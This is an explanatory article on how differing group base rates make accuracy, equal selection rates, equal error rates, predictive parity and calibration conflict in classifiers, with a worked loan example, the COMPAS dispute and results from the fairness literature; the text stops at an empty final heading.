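# How base-rate differences between groups set accuracy against equal benefit

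## What is a base rate, and what would equal accuracy or equal benefit mean?

A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually belong to the class being predicted. If 30 of every 100 loan applicants in a group would repay, the group's base rate of repayment is 30%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) treats "prevalence" as a synonym for base rate. The base-rate gap is the difference between two groups' base rates, in percentage points.

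Base rates matter to fairness because banks, courts and employers now rely on classifiers, which sort people into two classes using rules usually fitted to past records. When groups have different base rates, a classifier cannot in general be as accurate as possible, make mistakes equally often in every group and also give favourable decisions to an equal share of each group. The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once. The debate revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

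The positive class is the outcome being predicted, whether good or bad, and a positive decision may help or hurt the person who receives it. For a loan applicant, positive means "will repay", and the loan that follows is a benefit. In Chouldechova's study of COMPAS, positive means "will reoffend", and the high-risk label that follows can bring a stricter penalty.

### One group in a table

Suppose 1,000 people from a group called B apply for loans. The lender approves some and refuses the rest, and each applicant would either repay a loan or default. Counting the applicants by decision and outcome gives four numbers, which machine-learning researchers arrange in a table called a confusion matrix.

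| Group B | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 215 | 85 | 300 |
| Would default | 54 | 646 | 700 |
| Total | 269 | 731 | 1,000 |

The base rate comes from the row totals, where 300 of 1,000, or 30%, are repayers. The lender's decisions today can't change it. The selection rate comes from the column totals, where 269 of 1,000, or about 27%, receive a loan. Because a loan is a benefit, the selection rate is also the group's benefit, regardless of whether the right people got the money. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, meaning repayers approved plus defaulters refused, which is 215 + 646 = 861 of 1,000, or 86.1%.

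Of the 300 people who would repay, 215 get a loan, so the true positive rate is about 72%. Of the 700 who would default, 54 get one, so the false positive rate is about 8%. The precision of a positive decision is the share of approved people who repay, which here is 215 of 269, or 80%.

These numbers hang together. Writing p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, express the selection rate as a weighted average of the other two rates:

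selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For group B that is 0.3 × 0.718 + 0.7 × 0.077 = 0.269. Accuracy and precision follow in the same way:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

precision = p × TPR ÷ selection rate

All three formulas include the base rate. A lender could therefore treat repayers the same way in both groups, and do the same for defaulters, yet still end up with different selection rates and precision for each group.

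Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give an invented parole example in which only the base rate changes. A forecast of success counts as the favourable decision because it makes release more likely. Half of 1,000 women succeed on parole, and the algorithm correctly identifies 60% of the successes and 60% of the failures. The men have the same number of successes but twice as many failures, so a third of them succeed. The algorithm still correctly identifies 60% of the successes and 60% of the failures. But only 43% of the men forecast to succeed do so, compared with 60% of the women, and 47% of men receive that forecast, compared with 50% of women.

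### Five kinds of equality

Each fairness criterion requires one of these quantities to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, Y is the true label (1 for someone who would repay), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval), G is the group, and Pr(… | …) is the probability of the first condition among people who meet the second.

Accuracy parity holds when the share of correct decisions is the same in every group:

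Pr(Ŷ = Y | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = Y | G = B)

Berk and colleagues call equal accuracy "overall accuracy equality." They observe that people seldom use it because it does not separate accuracy on successes from accuracy on failures. A lender could satisfy it by rejecting good applicants in one group and funding bad ones in the other.

Equal benefit is statistical parity, also known as demographic parity or impact parity. It requires the same selection rate in every group:

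Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This formula does not use the true label, so an auditor can check it without knowing how anyone's case turned out. Bargh and colleagues cite this as a reason for the formula's popularity, since reliable outcome data are often scarce. They show that a test used by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is equivalent to it. The institute applies that test when an agency profiles people to choose whom to investigate, so a positive decision means being investigated, which is a burden.

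Under equalized odds, people with the same true label have the same chance of a positive decision whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, the condition equalizes true positive rates, and with y = 0, it equalizes false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan must be approved at the same rate in each group, while approval rates for people who would not repay can differ.

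Predictive parity concerns precision. A positive decision must be correct equally often in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Calibration applies one step earlier, to the score behind the decision. Many classifiers first estimate a probability S and then approve everyone above some cutoff. The score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 70%, 70% turn out positive, in every group and likewise for every other score:

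Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Chouldechova uses a slightly looser form, in which the predicted outcome must be equally frequent in both groups among people with the same score, but that frequency need not equal the score. This suits COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 rather than as probabilities.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Calibration compares people who have the same score, while predictive parity compares everyone above the cutoff, and those people may score well above it in one group but only just above it in the other.

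### The loan example

Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans. In group A, 50% would repay, and in group B, 30% would, so the base-rate gap is 20 percentage points. A positive decision means receiving a loan, which we treat as a benefit. The lender cannot see who would repay, but it has a screening signal, a single number for each applicant. The signal follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 2 among repayers and another with mean 0 among defaulters, both with standard deviation 1. These distributions are the same in A and B, so the signal is equally informative about both groups and only the base rates differ.

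If the lender wants as many correct decisions as possible, it should approve exactly those applicants who are more likely than not to repay. Approving someone with a 60% chance of repaying is right 60% of the time, and refusing that person is right 40% of the time. For an applicant with signal x, Bayes' rule gives the odds of repayment as the group's prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

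odds of repayment = p ÷ (1 − p) × e^(2x − 2)

The odds are even when x = 1 − ½ ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). In group A the prior odds are 1, so the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is 1.00. In group B the prior odds are 3 to 7, which raises the cutoff to 1.42.

The lender thus requires the same probability of repayment, 50%, from everyone, but a higher signal from applicants in B than from those in A. An applicant with a signal of 1.2 has a 60% chance of repaying if she belongs to A and a 39% chance if she belongs to B, so she gets the loan only if she belongs to A. The most accurate rule therefore violates treatment parity, the requirement that a rule not use group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend decisions of this kind as a starting point because they treat people with similar estimated risk similarly.

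| Most accurate rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Cutoff on the signal | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Selection rate (benefit) | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| True positive rate | 84.1% | 71.8% |
| False positive rate | 15.9% | 7.7% |
| Precision | 84.1% | 79.9% |

Across both groups the lender decides correctly 85.1% of the time, and no rule using this signal does better. The estimated probabilities are calibrated by construction, but none of the other four criteria holds exactly. Equal accuracy comes closest. Accuracy is higher in B, the group with fewer loans, because a lender who refused everyone in B would be right 70% of the time, while the same policy in A would be right only half the time. Yet a creditworthy applicant in B has a 28% chance of refusal, compared with 16% in A. The gap in benefit is 23 points, wider than the gap in base rates.

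How far the groups diverge depends on the signal as well as on the base rates, because when the evidence about individuals is weak, decisions depend more on their group's base rate. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated two groups with the same base rates as in the loan example, 50% and 30%, but a weaker signal. In their simulation, a positive decision labels a person high-risk, which is a burden. With the same 50% cutoff on the probability, overall accuracy fell to 75.1%, and the true positive rates were 71.8% and 47.4%, twice as far apart as in the loan example.

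The loan example also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) make the same simplification in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, but note that a bank may lose more on a borrower who defaults than on a good customer it turns away. Such a bank would require more than a 50% chance of repayment, and both cutoffs would rise.

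### Gaps in real data

Gaps of this size occur in the datasets researchers use to test fair classifiers. Zafar and colleagues report the counts for two of the best known, a set of COMPAS records compiled by the news organisation ProPublica and the Adult dataset of US census records on income. They treat a positive classification as a benefit in both.

| Dataset and positive class | Group | Positives | Group size | Base rate |
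|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: does not reoffend within two years | Black defendants | 1,514 | 3,175 | 48% |
| | White defendants | 1,281 | 2,103 | 61% |
| Adult: earns more than $50,000 a year | Men | 9,539 | 30,527 | 31% |
| | Women | 1,669 | 14,695 | 11% |

The base-rate gap is 13 points in COMPAS and 20 in Adult, the same as between the two groups of loan applicants. Adult is the more extreme in relative terms, since men are nearly three times as likely as women to be in the positive class. (The total row of the published Adult table has its two columns swapped. It lists 34,014 high earners, or 75%, but the rows add up to 11,208, or 25%.) Zafar and colleagues' third dataset, of police stops in New York, was so lopsided that they balanced its classes before training.

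Analysts choose which outcome counts as positive, and switching the choice reverses which group has the higher base rate. Chouldechova uses a slightly different selection of the same ProPublica records, counts reoffending as positive, and reports base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Under that choice, the group with the higher base rate more often receives the burden.

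A recorded gap between groups can have several causes, which cannot be distinguished from the figures alone. It may reflect a real difference in circumstances. Bargh and colleagues imagine mortgage applicants of whom 33% of experienced workers but only 10% of young ones repay on time, because the older group has steadier finances. The gap may also come from biased recording. Courts observe only arrests and convictions, not reoffending itself, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Re-arrest, as Darapaneni and colleagues put it, "measures policing as much as offending". The gap may also come from selective observation. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records on a group it has mostly refused cover only the few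 it accepted. In the loan example, 50% and 30% are assumed to be the true rates, but a real lender has only estimates, which may be less accurate for one group than for the other.

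## Can a classifier be equally accurate in both groups and give both the same benefit?

Yes, but if the base rates differ, it has to make mistakes, and those mistakes must differ between the groups. A lender that is equally accurate in both groups and approves the same share of each must wrongly refuse a larger share of the group with the higher base rate and wrongly approve a larger share of the other.

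A perfect classifier is equally accurate in both groups, but it cannot give them the same benefit if their base rates differ. In the loan example, a perfect lender would approve everyone who will repay and no one else, which is 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Accuracy parity holds because accuracy is 100% in both groups, and equalized odds holds because every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does. But the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, the full base-rate gap. Statistical parity therefore rules out the perfect classifier, while accuracy parity and equalized odds allow it. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) use this contrast to motivate a training method that aims for equal accuracy and equal error rates instead of equal benefit.

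### Why equal benefit forces errors

A lender's approvals consist of the repayers, minus those it wrongly refuses, plus the defaulters it wrongly approves. As shares of the whole group:

selection rate = base rate − wrongly refused + wrongly approved

Under the most accurate rule, group B's selection rate is its base rate minus false negatives plus false positives, or 30% − 8.5% + 5.4% = 26.9%. The error rate is the sum of the false negatives and false positives, here 13.9%. It can never be smaller than the gap between the selection rate and the base rate, because only mistakes can make the two rates differ.

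Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use this fact to prove a lower bound on error under statistical parity. Let both groups have the same selection rate s, and let their base rates be p_A and p_B. Then:

error in A ≥ |p_A − s|

error in B ≥ |s − p_B|

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − s| + |s − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

By the triangle inequality, the distances from p_A to s and from s to p_B add up to at least the distance from p_A to p_B. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. This bound holds for any algorithm, so more data or a larger model cannot remove it.

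In the loan example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group's error rate must be 10% or higher. Zhao and Gordon apply the bound to the Adult census data, where the base-rate gap between men and women is 19.7 points. Any classifier that labels equal shares of men and women as high earners must misclassify at least 9.85% of the men or at least 9.85% of the women.

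The bound adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, which matters when one group is smaller. Men make up 67% of the Adult records. A classifier that labels 31% of each sex as high earners, matching the men's base rate, could be right about every man and wrong about 19.7% of women. Its overall error would be only 6.4%, which doesn't show that all the mistakes are about women.

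### How tight the bound is

Zhao and Gordon show that a classifier can reach the bound in an extreme case, where everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative, so the base-rate gap is 100 points. Approving everybody satisfies statistical parity. The error rate is then 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, and these add up to 100 points, the same as the gap.

When the gap is less extreme, the classifier needs some randomness. Zhao and Gordon (2022), in the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, start from the most accurate classifier for each group and construct a randomized one that satisfies parity at the lowest possible error. In the loan example, suppose the lender can predict perfectly who will repay and has 1,000 applicants in each group. It draws lots to refuse 100 of the 500 repayers in A and to approve 100 of the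 700 defaulters in B. Each group then gets 400 loans and has an error rate of 10%, so the two error rates add up to exactly 20 percentage points. Any common approval rate between 30% and 50% can achieve the same total, but only 40% gives both groups the same error rate. Even then, the mistakes in A are all refused repayers, while those in B are all approved defaulters.

Real lenders can't predict repayment perfectly, and for them the bound is often too low to be informative. In the loan example, the bound is 20 points, but even the most accurate rule, which ignores parity, has error rates of 15.9% and 13.9%, a sum of 29.8 points. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing Predictors* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) shows that the base-rate gap is the exact minimum for this sum under parity when the available information determines every outcome. The paper also derives the minimum for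 noisy data, which depends on the base rates and on how the predicted probabilities are distributed in each group.

A lender might also settle for nearly equal benefit. Zhao and Gordon show that the bound then loosens by one point for every point of difference in selection rates:

error in A + error in B ≥ base-rate gap − selection gap

If the lender in the loan example accepts a selection gap of 5 points, the errors must add up to at least 15 points. At a selection gap of 20 points, the bound reaches zero and a perfect classifier is possible.

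### What happened on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon then trained neural networks on Adult to predict high income, using adversarial debiasing. In this technique, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict each person's sex from the features the first network has learned, and the first network is penalized when the adversary succeeds. If the learned features contain no information about sex, predictions based on them satisfy statistical parity. Zhao and Gordon varied only the weight of this penalty.

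| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 11.6 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

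A weight of 5 removed most of the selection gap and added less than one point to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 barely narrowed the gap further but added another 3.5 points of error. The results agree with the theorem but don't test it closely, because even the network with no adversary had errors adding up to 27.5 points, more than the 19.7 that exact parity requires.

Near-equal benefit did not bring equal accuracy. At a weight of 5, the sum and difference in the table imply that the network was wrong about 20% of men and 9% of women, much as before. Zhao and Gordon had reason to hope for more equal accuracy. They prove that the difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: the unavoidable error in the two groups, the distance between the groups' feature distributions, and how often the best rules for the two groups disagree. Adversarial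 training reduces the second quantity, so it can help to equalize accuracy if the other two are small.

But the three quantities always add up to at least the base-rate gap, because two groups can have different base rates only if their features differ, the best rules for predicting from those features differ, or noise accounts for the discrepancy. On Adult, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the two groups' error rates will be less than 19.7 points apart.

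### Equal error rates pass on part of the gap

Under equalized odds the groups share the same TPR and FPR, so only the base rate p differs in the formula for the selection rate, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

selection gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

The same subtraction works for accuracy. Writing TNR for the true negative rate, the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses, accuracy is p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, so:

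accuracy gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − TNR)

In the loan example, the simplest way to satisfy equalized odds is to give everyone the same cutoff on the screening signal. This works because the signal has the same distribution among repayers in both groups, and the same distribution among defaulters. At a cutoff of 1, the lender approves 84.1% of repayers and refuses 84.1% of defaulters, so its accuracy is 84.1% in each group. This is a point below the 85.1% of the most accurate rule, and the lender does not need to know anyone's group. But TPR − FPR is 0.841 − 0.159 = 0.683, so about two-thirds of the base-rate gap carries over into the approval rates, which are 50.0% for A and 36.3% for B.

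Other cutoffs shared by both groups satisfy equalized odds without equalizing accuracy. If the lender applied B's stricter cutoff of 1.42 to everyone, it would approve 71.8% of repayers and refuse 92.3% of defaulters. It would be right about 82.0% of applicants in A and 86.1% in B. Accuracy would be higher in B because a larger share of B's applicants default, and at this cutoff the lender misjudges defaulters less often than repayers.

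Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was an open question whether a classifier could guarantee both equalized odds and accuracy parity. They showed that one can, using a method that trains on the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates on positives and on negatives. By the accuracy identity, if base rates differ, a classifier with equalized odds has accuracy parity exactly when its error rate is the same on positives as on negatives. In their experiments, this method was the only one to reach accuracy parity on a dataset with imbalanced classes, though it lost some predictive performance. They also proved that under equalized odds the selection gap is never larger than the base-rate gap, which follows from the selection identity because TPR − FPR is at most 1.

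McNamara (2019) proves the selection identity in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* and calls the result "partially equalized outcomes". If the classifier is better than chance but imperfect, TPR − FPR lies strictly between 0 and 1. The groups' selection rates must then be closer together than their base rates, but not equal.

He illustrates the problem with ProPublica's records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where a positive prediction means "will reoffend" and burdens the defendant. He fitted a standard statistical model, logistic regression, to predict reoffending from age, sex, race and criminal history. In the test data, 54.1% of African-American defendants reoffended, compared with 39.9% of other defendants, and the model's average predictions were close, at 55.2% and 40.7%. Yet among people who did not reoffend, the average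 predicted risk was 47.8% for African-Americans and 36.2% for others. The model reproduced the gap in reoffence rates almost exactly, and an imperfect model that does so cannot satisfy equalized odds.

McNamara's model gave reoffenders an average predicted risk of 55.7% and non-reoffenders 41.4%, a difference of only 14 points. The identity implies that if the model had kept those averages and satisfied equalized odds, the two groups' average predicted risks would have differed by about 2 points, even though their reoffence rates differed by 14. A weak predictor that has equal error rates in both groups therefore comes close to statistical parity, because its decisions depend so little on what people will actually do.

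The selection gap can differ from these figures if the groups' error rates are allowed to be slightly unequal. McNamara lets each group's true and false positive rates differ from the overall rates by up to a fixed proportion. In the loan example with a cutoff near 1, a tolerance of 5% would allow a selection gap between roughly 9 and 18 percentage points. The tolerance would have to be about 16% for the gap to reach zero.

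### Why equalized odds and statistical parity conflict

Statistical parity requires a selection gap of zero. Under equalized odds, the selection gap is the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), so both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. In the second case, the decisions are uninformative about who will repay. A lender that draws lots or approves everybody satisfies both criteria.

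Bargh and colleagues map this conflict on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a fixed selection rate q, the possible pairs of rates for a group with base rate p form a straight line:

TPR = q ÷ p − ((1 − p) ÷ p) × FPR

The slope depends only on the base rate. In the loan example, the line for A falls by 1 point for each point to the right, and the line for B falls by 2.33. If both groups have the same selection rate, q, their lines cross only where the true positive rate and the false positive rate both equal q. That point is on the diagonal, where the classifier does no better than chance.

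A useful classifier operates above the diagonal. Moving its cutoff traces out a curve of achievable rates, called the ROC curve, and the two groups' lines meet this curve at different points. The lender can therefore equalize selection rates by putting each group at its own point on the curve, or equalize error rates by putting both groups at the same point.

Their mortgage example illustrates the choice with base rates of 33% for experienced workers and 10% for young ones. The bank preselects applicants who seem likely to repay on time, and being preselected is a benefit.

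| How the bank preselects | Group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | Experienced | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | Young | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Equalized odds | Experienced | 70% | 30% | 43% |
| | Young | 70% | 30% | 34% |
| Parity with equal true positive rates | Experienced | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| | Young | 70% | 26% | 30% |
| Parity with equal false positive rates | Experienced | 45% | 30% | 35% |
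| | Young | 80% | 30% | 35% |

The Dutch human rights institute's guidance on profiling recommends the parity test but does not explicitly mention error rates. Bargh and colleagues therefore warn that an auditor who follows it and finds equal selection rates could miss that innocent people in one group are investigated more often than innocent people in another. They add that a system with unequal selection rates may have the same error rates for every group. They recommend examining base rates before relying on the parity test, even if an auditor can only estimate them.

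Between exact equality and no constraint at all, a designer can trade one kind of inequality for another. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit on that trade. For yes-or-no decisions it reads:

TPR − FPR ≤ (selection gap + error-rate gap) ÷ base-rate gap

The error-rate gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rates (TPR) and in false positive rates (FPR). The limit applies to TPR − FPR in each group. In the loan example, if a lender wants a TPR − FPR of 0.683, the selection gap and the error-rate gap must add up to at least 13.7 points. Using a cutoff of 1 for both groups meets this limit exactly, with all 13.7 points in the selection gap. To reduce that gap while keeping equalized odds, the lender could reject a random half of applicants and apply the cutoff to the rest. This would halve both the selection gap, to 6.8 points, and TPR − FPR.

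Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three established methods for learning features that hide group membership, using Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. None of the methods kept more predictive information than the limit allows, and most kept far less. The base-rate gap therefore explains only part of the information such methods lose in practice.

### Equal accuracy and equal benefit together

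A lender that gives up equalized odds can have both equal accuracy and equal benefit by choosing a separate cutoff for each group. Suppose it approves the same share of both groups and raises that share from 0% to 100%. When it refuses everyone, it is right about 50% of A and 70% of B. When it approves everyone, it is right about 50% of A and 30% of B. Accuracy is higher in B at the start and higher in A at the end, so the two accuracies must be equal at some share in between. This holds for any screening signal and any pair of unequal base rates, as long as the lender can break ties at random.

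In the loan example, the two accuracies meet at cutoffs of about 1.40 for A and 0.84 for B. The lender then approves about 40% of each group and is right about 82.3% of each. For 1,000 applicants per group, rounded to whole people, the outcomes are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 363 | 263 |
| Repayers refused | 137 | 37 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 | 140 |
| Defaulters refused | 460 | 560 |
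| All approved | 403 | 403 |
| All correct decisions | 823 | 823 |

The lender makes 177 mistakes in each group. In A, most are refusals of people who would have repaid, and in B, most are loans to people who will default. In A, the lender refuses 27% of those who would repay and approves 8% of those who would default. In B, it refuses 12% and approves 20%. Berk and colleagues' objection to equal accuracy applies fully here, because the two equal totals consist mostly of opposite kinds of error. About 90% of A's borrowers repay, compared with 65% of B's.

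Under the most accurate rule, creditworthy applicants in B were more likely to be refused than those in A. A rule that equalizes benefit and accuracy reverses the disadvantage. The applicant with a signal of 1.2 now gets a loan only if she belongs to B, although she is more likely to repay if she belongs to A. Like the most accurate rule, this rule violates treatment parity.

The 100-person differences in the table are no accident. Subtracting the selection rate from the base rate gives the share wrongly refused minus the share wrongly approved. If both groups have the same selection rate and the same total error, then:

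wrongly refused in A − wrongly refused in B = ½ × base-rate gap

wrongly approved in B − wrongly approved in A = ½ × base-rate gap

Half of 20 points is 10 points, or 100 people in every 1,000. Neither equation includes the quality of the screening signal, so a better signal would reduce the total number of mistakes without reducing these differences. It would also widen the difference between the groups' refusal rates for repayers. With the signal in the example, the lender refuses 27% of A's repayers and 12% of B's, a difference of about 15 points. With a perfect signal, it would refuse 20% of A's repayers and none of B's.

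## Why can a score not mean the same thing and err equally often in both groups?

In the loan example, an applicant in group A is more likely to repay than an applicant in group B with the same signal. If the lender scores each applicant by how often people in her group with her signal repay, a score of 50% means the same thing in both groups, but B's repayers score lower on average than A's. If the lender ignores group membership, repayers have the same average score in both groups, but the scores are too low for A and too high for B.

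### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County with their later criminal records. A positive decision here is a high-risk label, which is a burden. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labeled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants had more often been labeled low-risk.

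Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was correct about equally often for both races, so predictive parity held. Chouldechova checked both arguments on ProPublica's data and found both right. If a score above 4 out of 10 counts as high-risk, her results imply a false positive rate of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Yet at that cutoff and higher ones, the label was correct roughly equally often for both groups. Criminal history explained only part of the difference in false positives. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds of a false high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

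ProPublica and Northpointe divided by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled high-risk, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people labeled high-risk had reoffended.

### One equation for precision and error rates

The base rate connects these two ways of counting. As shares of a whole group, the true positives are p × TPR and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. If PPV, short for positive predictive value, stands for precision, the ratio of false to true positives is:

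(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = ((1 − p) × FPR) ÷ (p × TPR)

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

Suppose two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate. Every term on the right side of the equation is then equal except p ÷ (1 − p), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal. The one useful exception is a classifier that makes no false positives. Its precision is 100% in both groups whatever their base rates, and it can miss the same share of actual positives in each.

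In the COMPAS data, the base rate of reoffending is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of reoffending are about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If precision is equal in both groups, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate must also be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The loan example shows the same conflict, except that a positive decision is now a benefit. At a common cutoff of 1, the lender approves 84.1% of repayers and 15.9% of defaulters in both groups. Repayers are 5.3 times as likely as defaulters to be approved, so the odds of repayment are 5.3 times as high among approved applicants as in their group overall. In A, the odds rise from 1:1 to 5.3:1, and 84% of approvals are correct. In B, they rise from 3:7 to about 2.3:1, and only 69% of approvals are correct. To raise B's precision to 84%, the lender would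 have to raise B's cutoff to 1.62.

| | Common cutoff: A | Common cutoff: B | Equal precision: A | Equal precision: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| True positive rate | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 64.7% |
| False positive rate | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Precision | 84.1% | 69.4% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Selection rate (benefit) | 50.0% | 36.3% | 50.0% | 23.1% |

Equal precision costs B's creditworthy applicants dearly, since 35% of them are now refused, compared with 16% of A's.

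A court could instead keep precision equal and equalize only the false positive rates. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to give up equal precision and equalize both error rates with a separate cutoff for each race.

Her reason is that unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose every defendant labeled high-risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap between the two groups' average penalties then equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the rates are 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the penalty is either one year or nothing, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve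 about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

### The same conflict for scores

A yes-or-no label discards information, so one might hope that a finer score could satisfy everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it cannot. They ask for three things:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
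- People who are truly positive have the same average score in each group.
- People who are truly negative have the same average score in each group.

The second and third conditions, which they call balance for the positive and negative classes, extend equalized odds from decisions to scores.

The proof starts with calibration. With a calibrated score, if 100 people each score 70%, their scores add up to 70, and 70 of them repay. The same holds at every other score, so a group's scores add up to its number of repayers. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate.

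Now let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The group's average score is a weighted average of the two, so:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Each group's base rate turns this equation into a line:

group A: y = 1 − x

group B: y = 1 − 2.33x

The lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer scores 100%. This is perfect prediction, the first of the theorem's two exceptions. The other is equal base rates, which make the two lines identical. The lender could then satisfy all three conditions by scoring everyone at the base rate, though this would not help it choose between applicants.

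The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to an algorithm's. In the loan example, the lender can satisfy either calibration or balance, depending on whether it uses group membership:

| | Score uses the group | Score ignores the group |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers' average score | 77.5% in A, 66.9% in B | 72.7% in both |
| Defaulters' average score | 22.5% in A, 14.2% in B | 18.2% in both |
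| Share who repay at a score of 40% | 40% in both | 50% in A, 30% in B |

### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show how a lender can equalize one kind of error across groups while keeping its score calibrated, and what the lender gives up by doing so. They measure a score's false positive rate as the average score of people whose actual outcome is negative, and its false negative rate as how far the average score of people whose actual outcome is positive falls short of 100%. When a score is calibrated, these two rates rise and fall together along a line specific to each group. To equalize one rate across groups, the lender has to move one group along its line.

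If the lender cannot improve the score of the group with the higher error, it can equalize the error only by making the other group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by picking some members of the better-predicted group at random, discarding what the lender knows about them, and giving them the group's base rate as their score. The score stays calibrated, and they prove that no other calibrated method reaches the same equality with fewer errors.

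Suppose the lender in the loan example wants repayers to have the same average score in both groups. It must lower the average for A's repayers from 77.5% to B's 66.9%, which it does by giving a randomly chosen 39% of A's applicants a score of 50%, whatever their signal. The average score of A's defaulters then rises from 22.5% to 33.1%, while that of B's defaulters stays at 14.2%. The gap between the two groups' defaulters more than doubles, from 8 points to 19, and nobody in B gets a more accurate score.

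Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. In the Adult data, a prediction of high income counts as a benefit because a recruiter might otherwise offer too low a salary. They could equalize false negatives between men and women, but doing so widened the difference in false positives. In the heart disease data, a positive prediction leads to medical attention, which helps sick people but burdens healthy ones. They equalized a weighted error rate across age groups, counting a false negative three times as much as a false positive. The scores needed little change because the weighted rates were already close.

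The method failed on COMPAS, where a high score is a burden. It was meant to raise the false positive rate of white defendants to that of Black defendants, but even giving every white defendant the same score, the white base rate, would not have raised it far enough. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most meaningful remedy in such a case is to improve predictions for the group with more errors, by collecting more data or more informative features.

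### A total that accuracy controls

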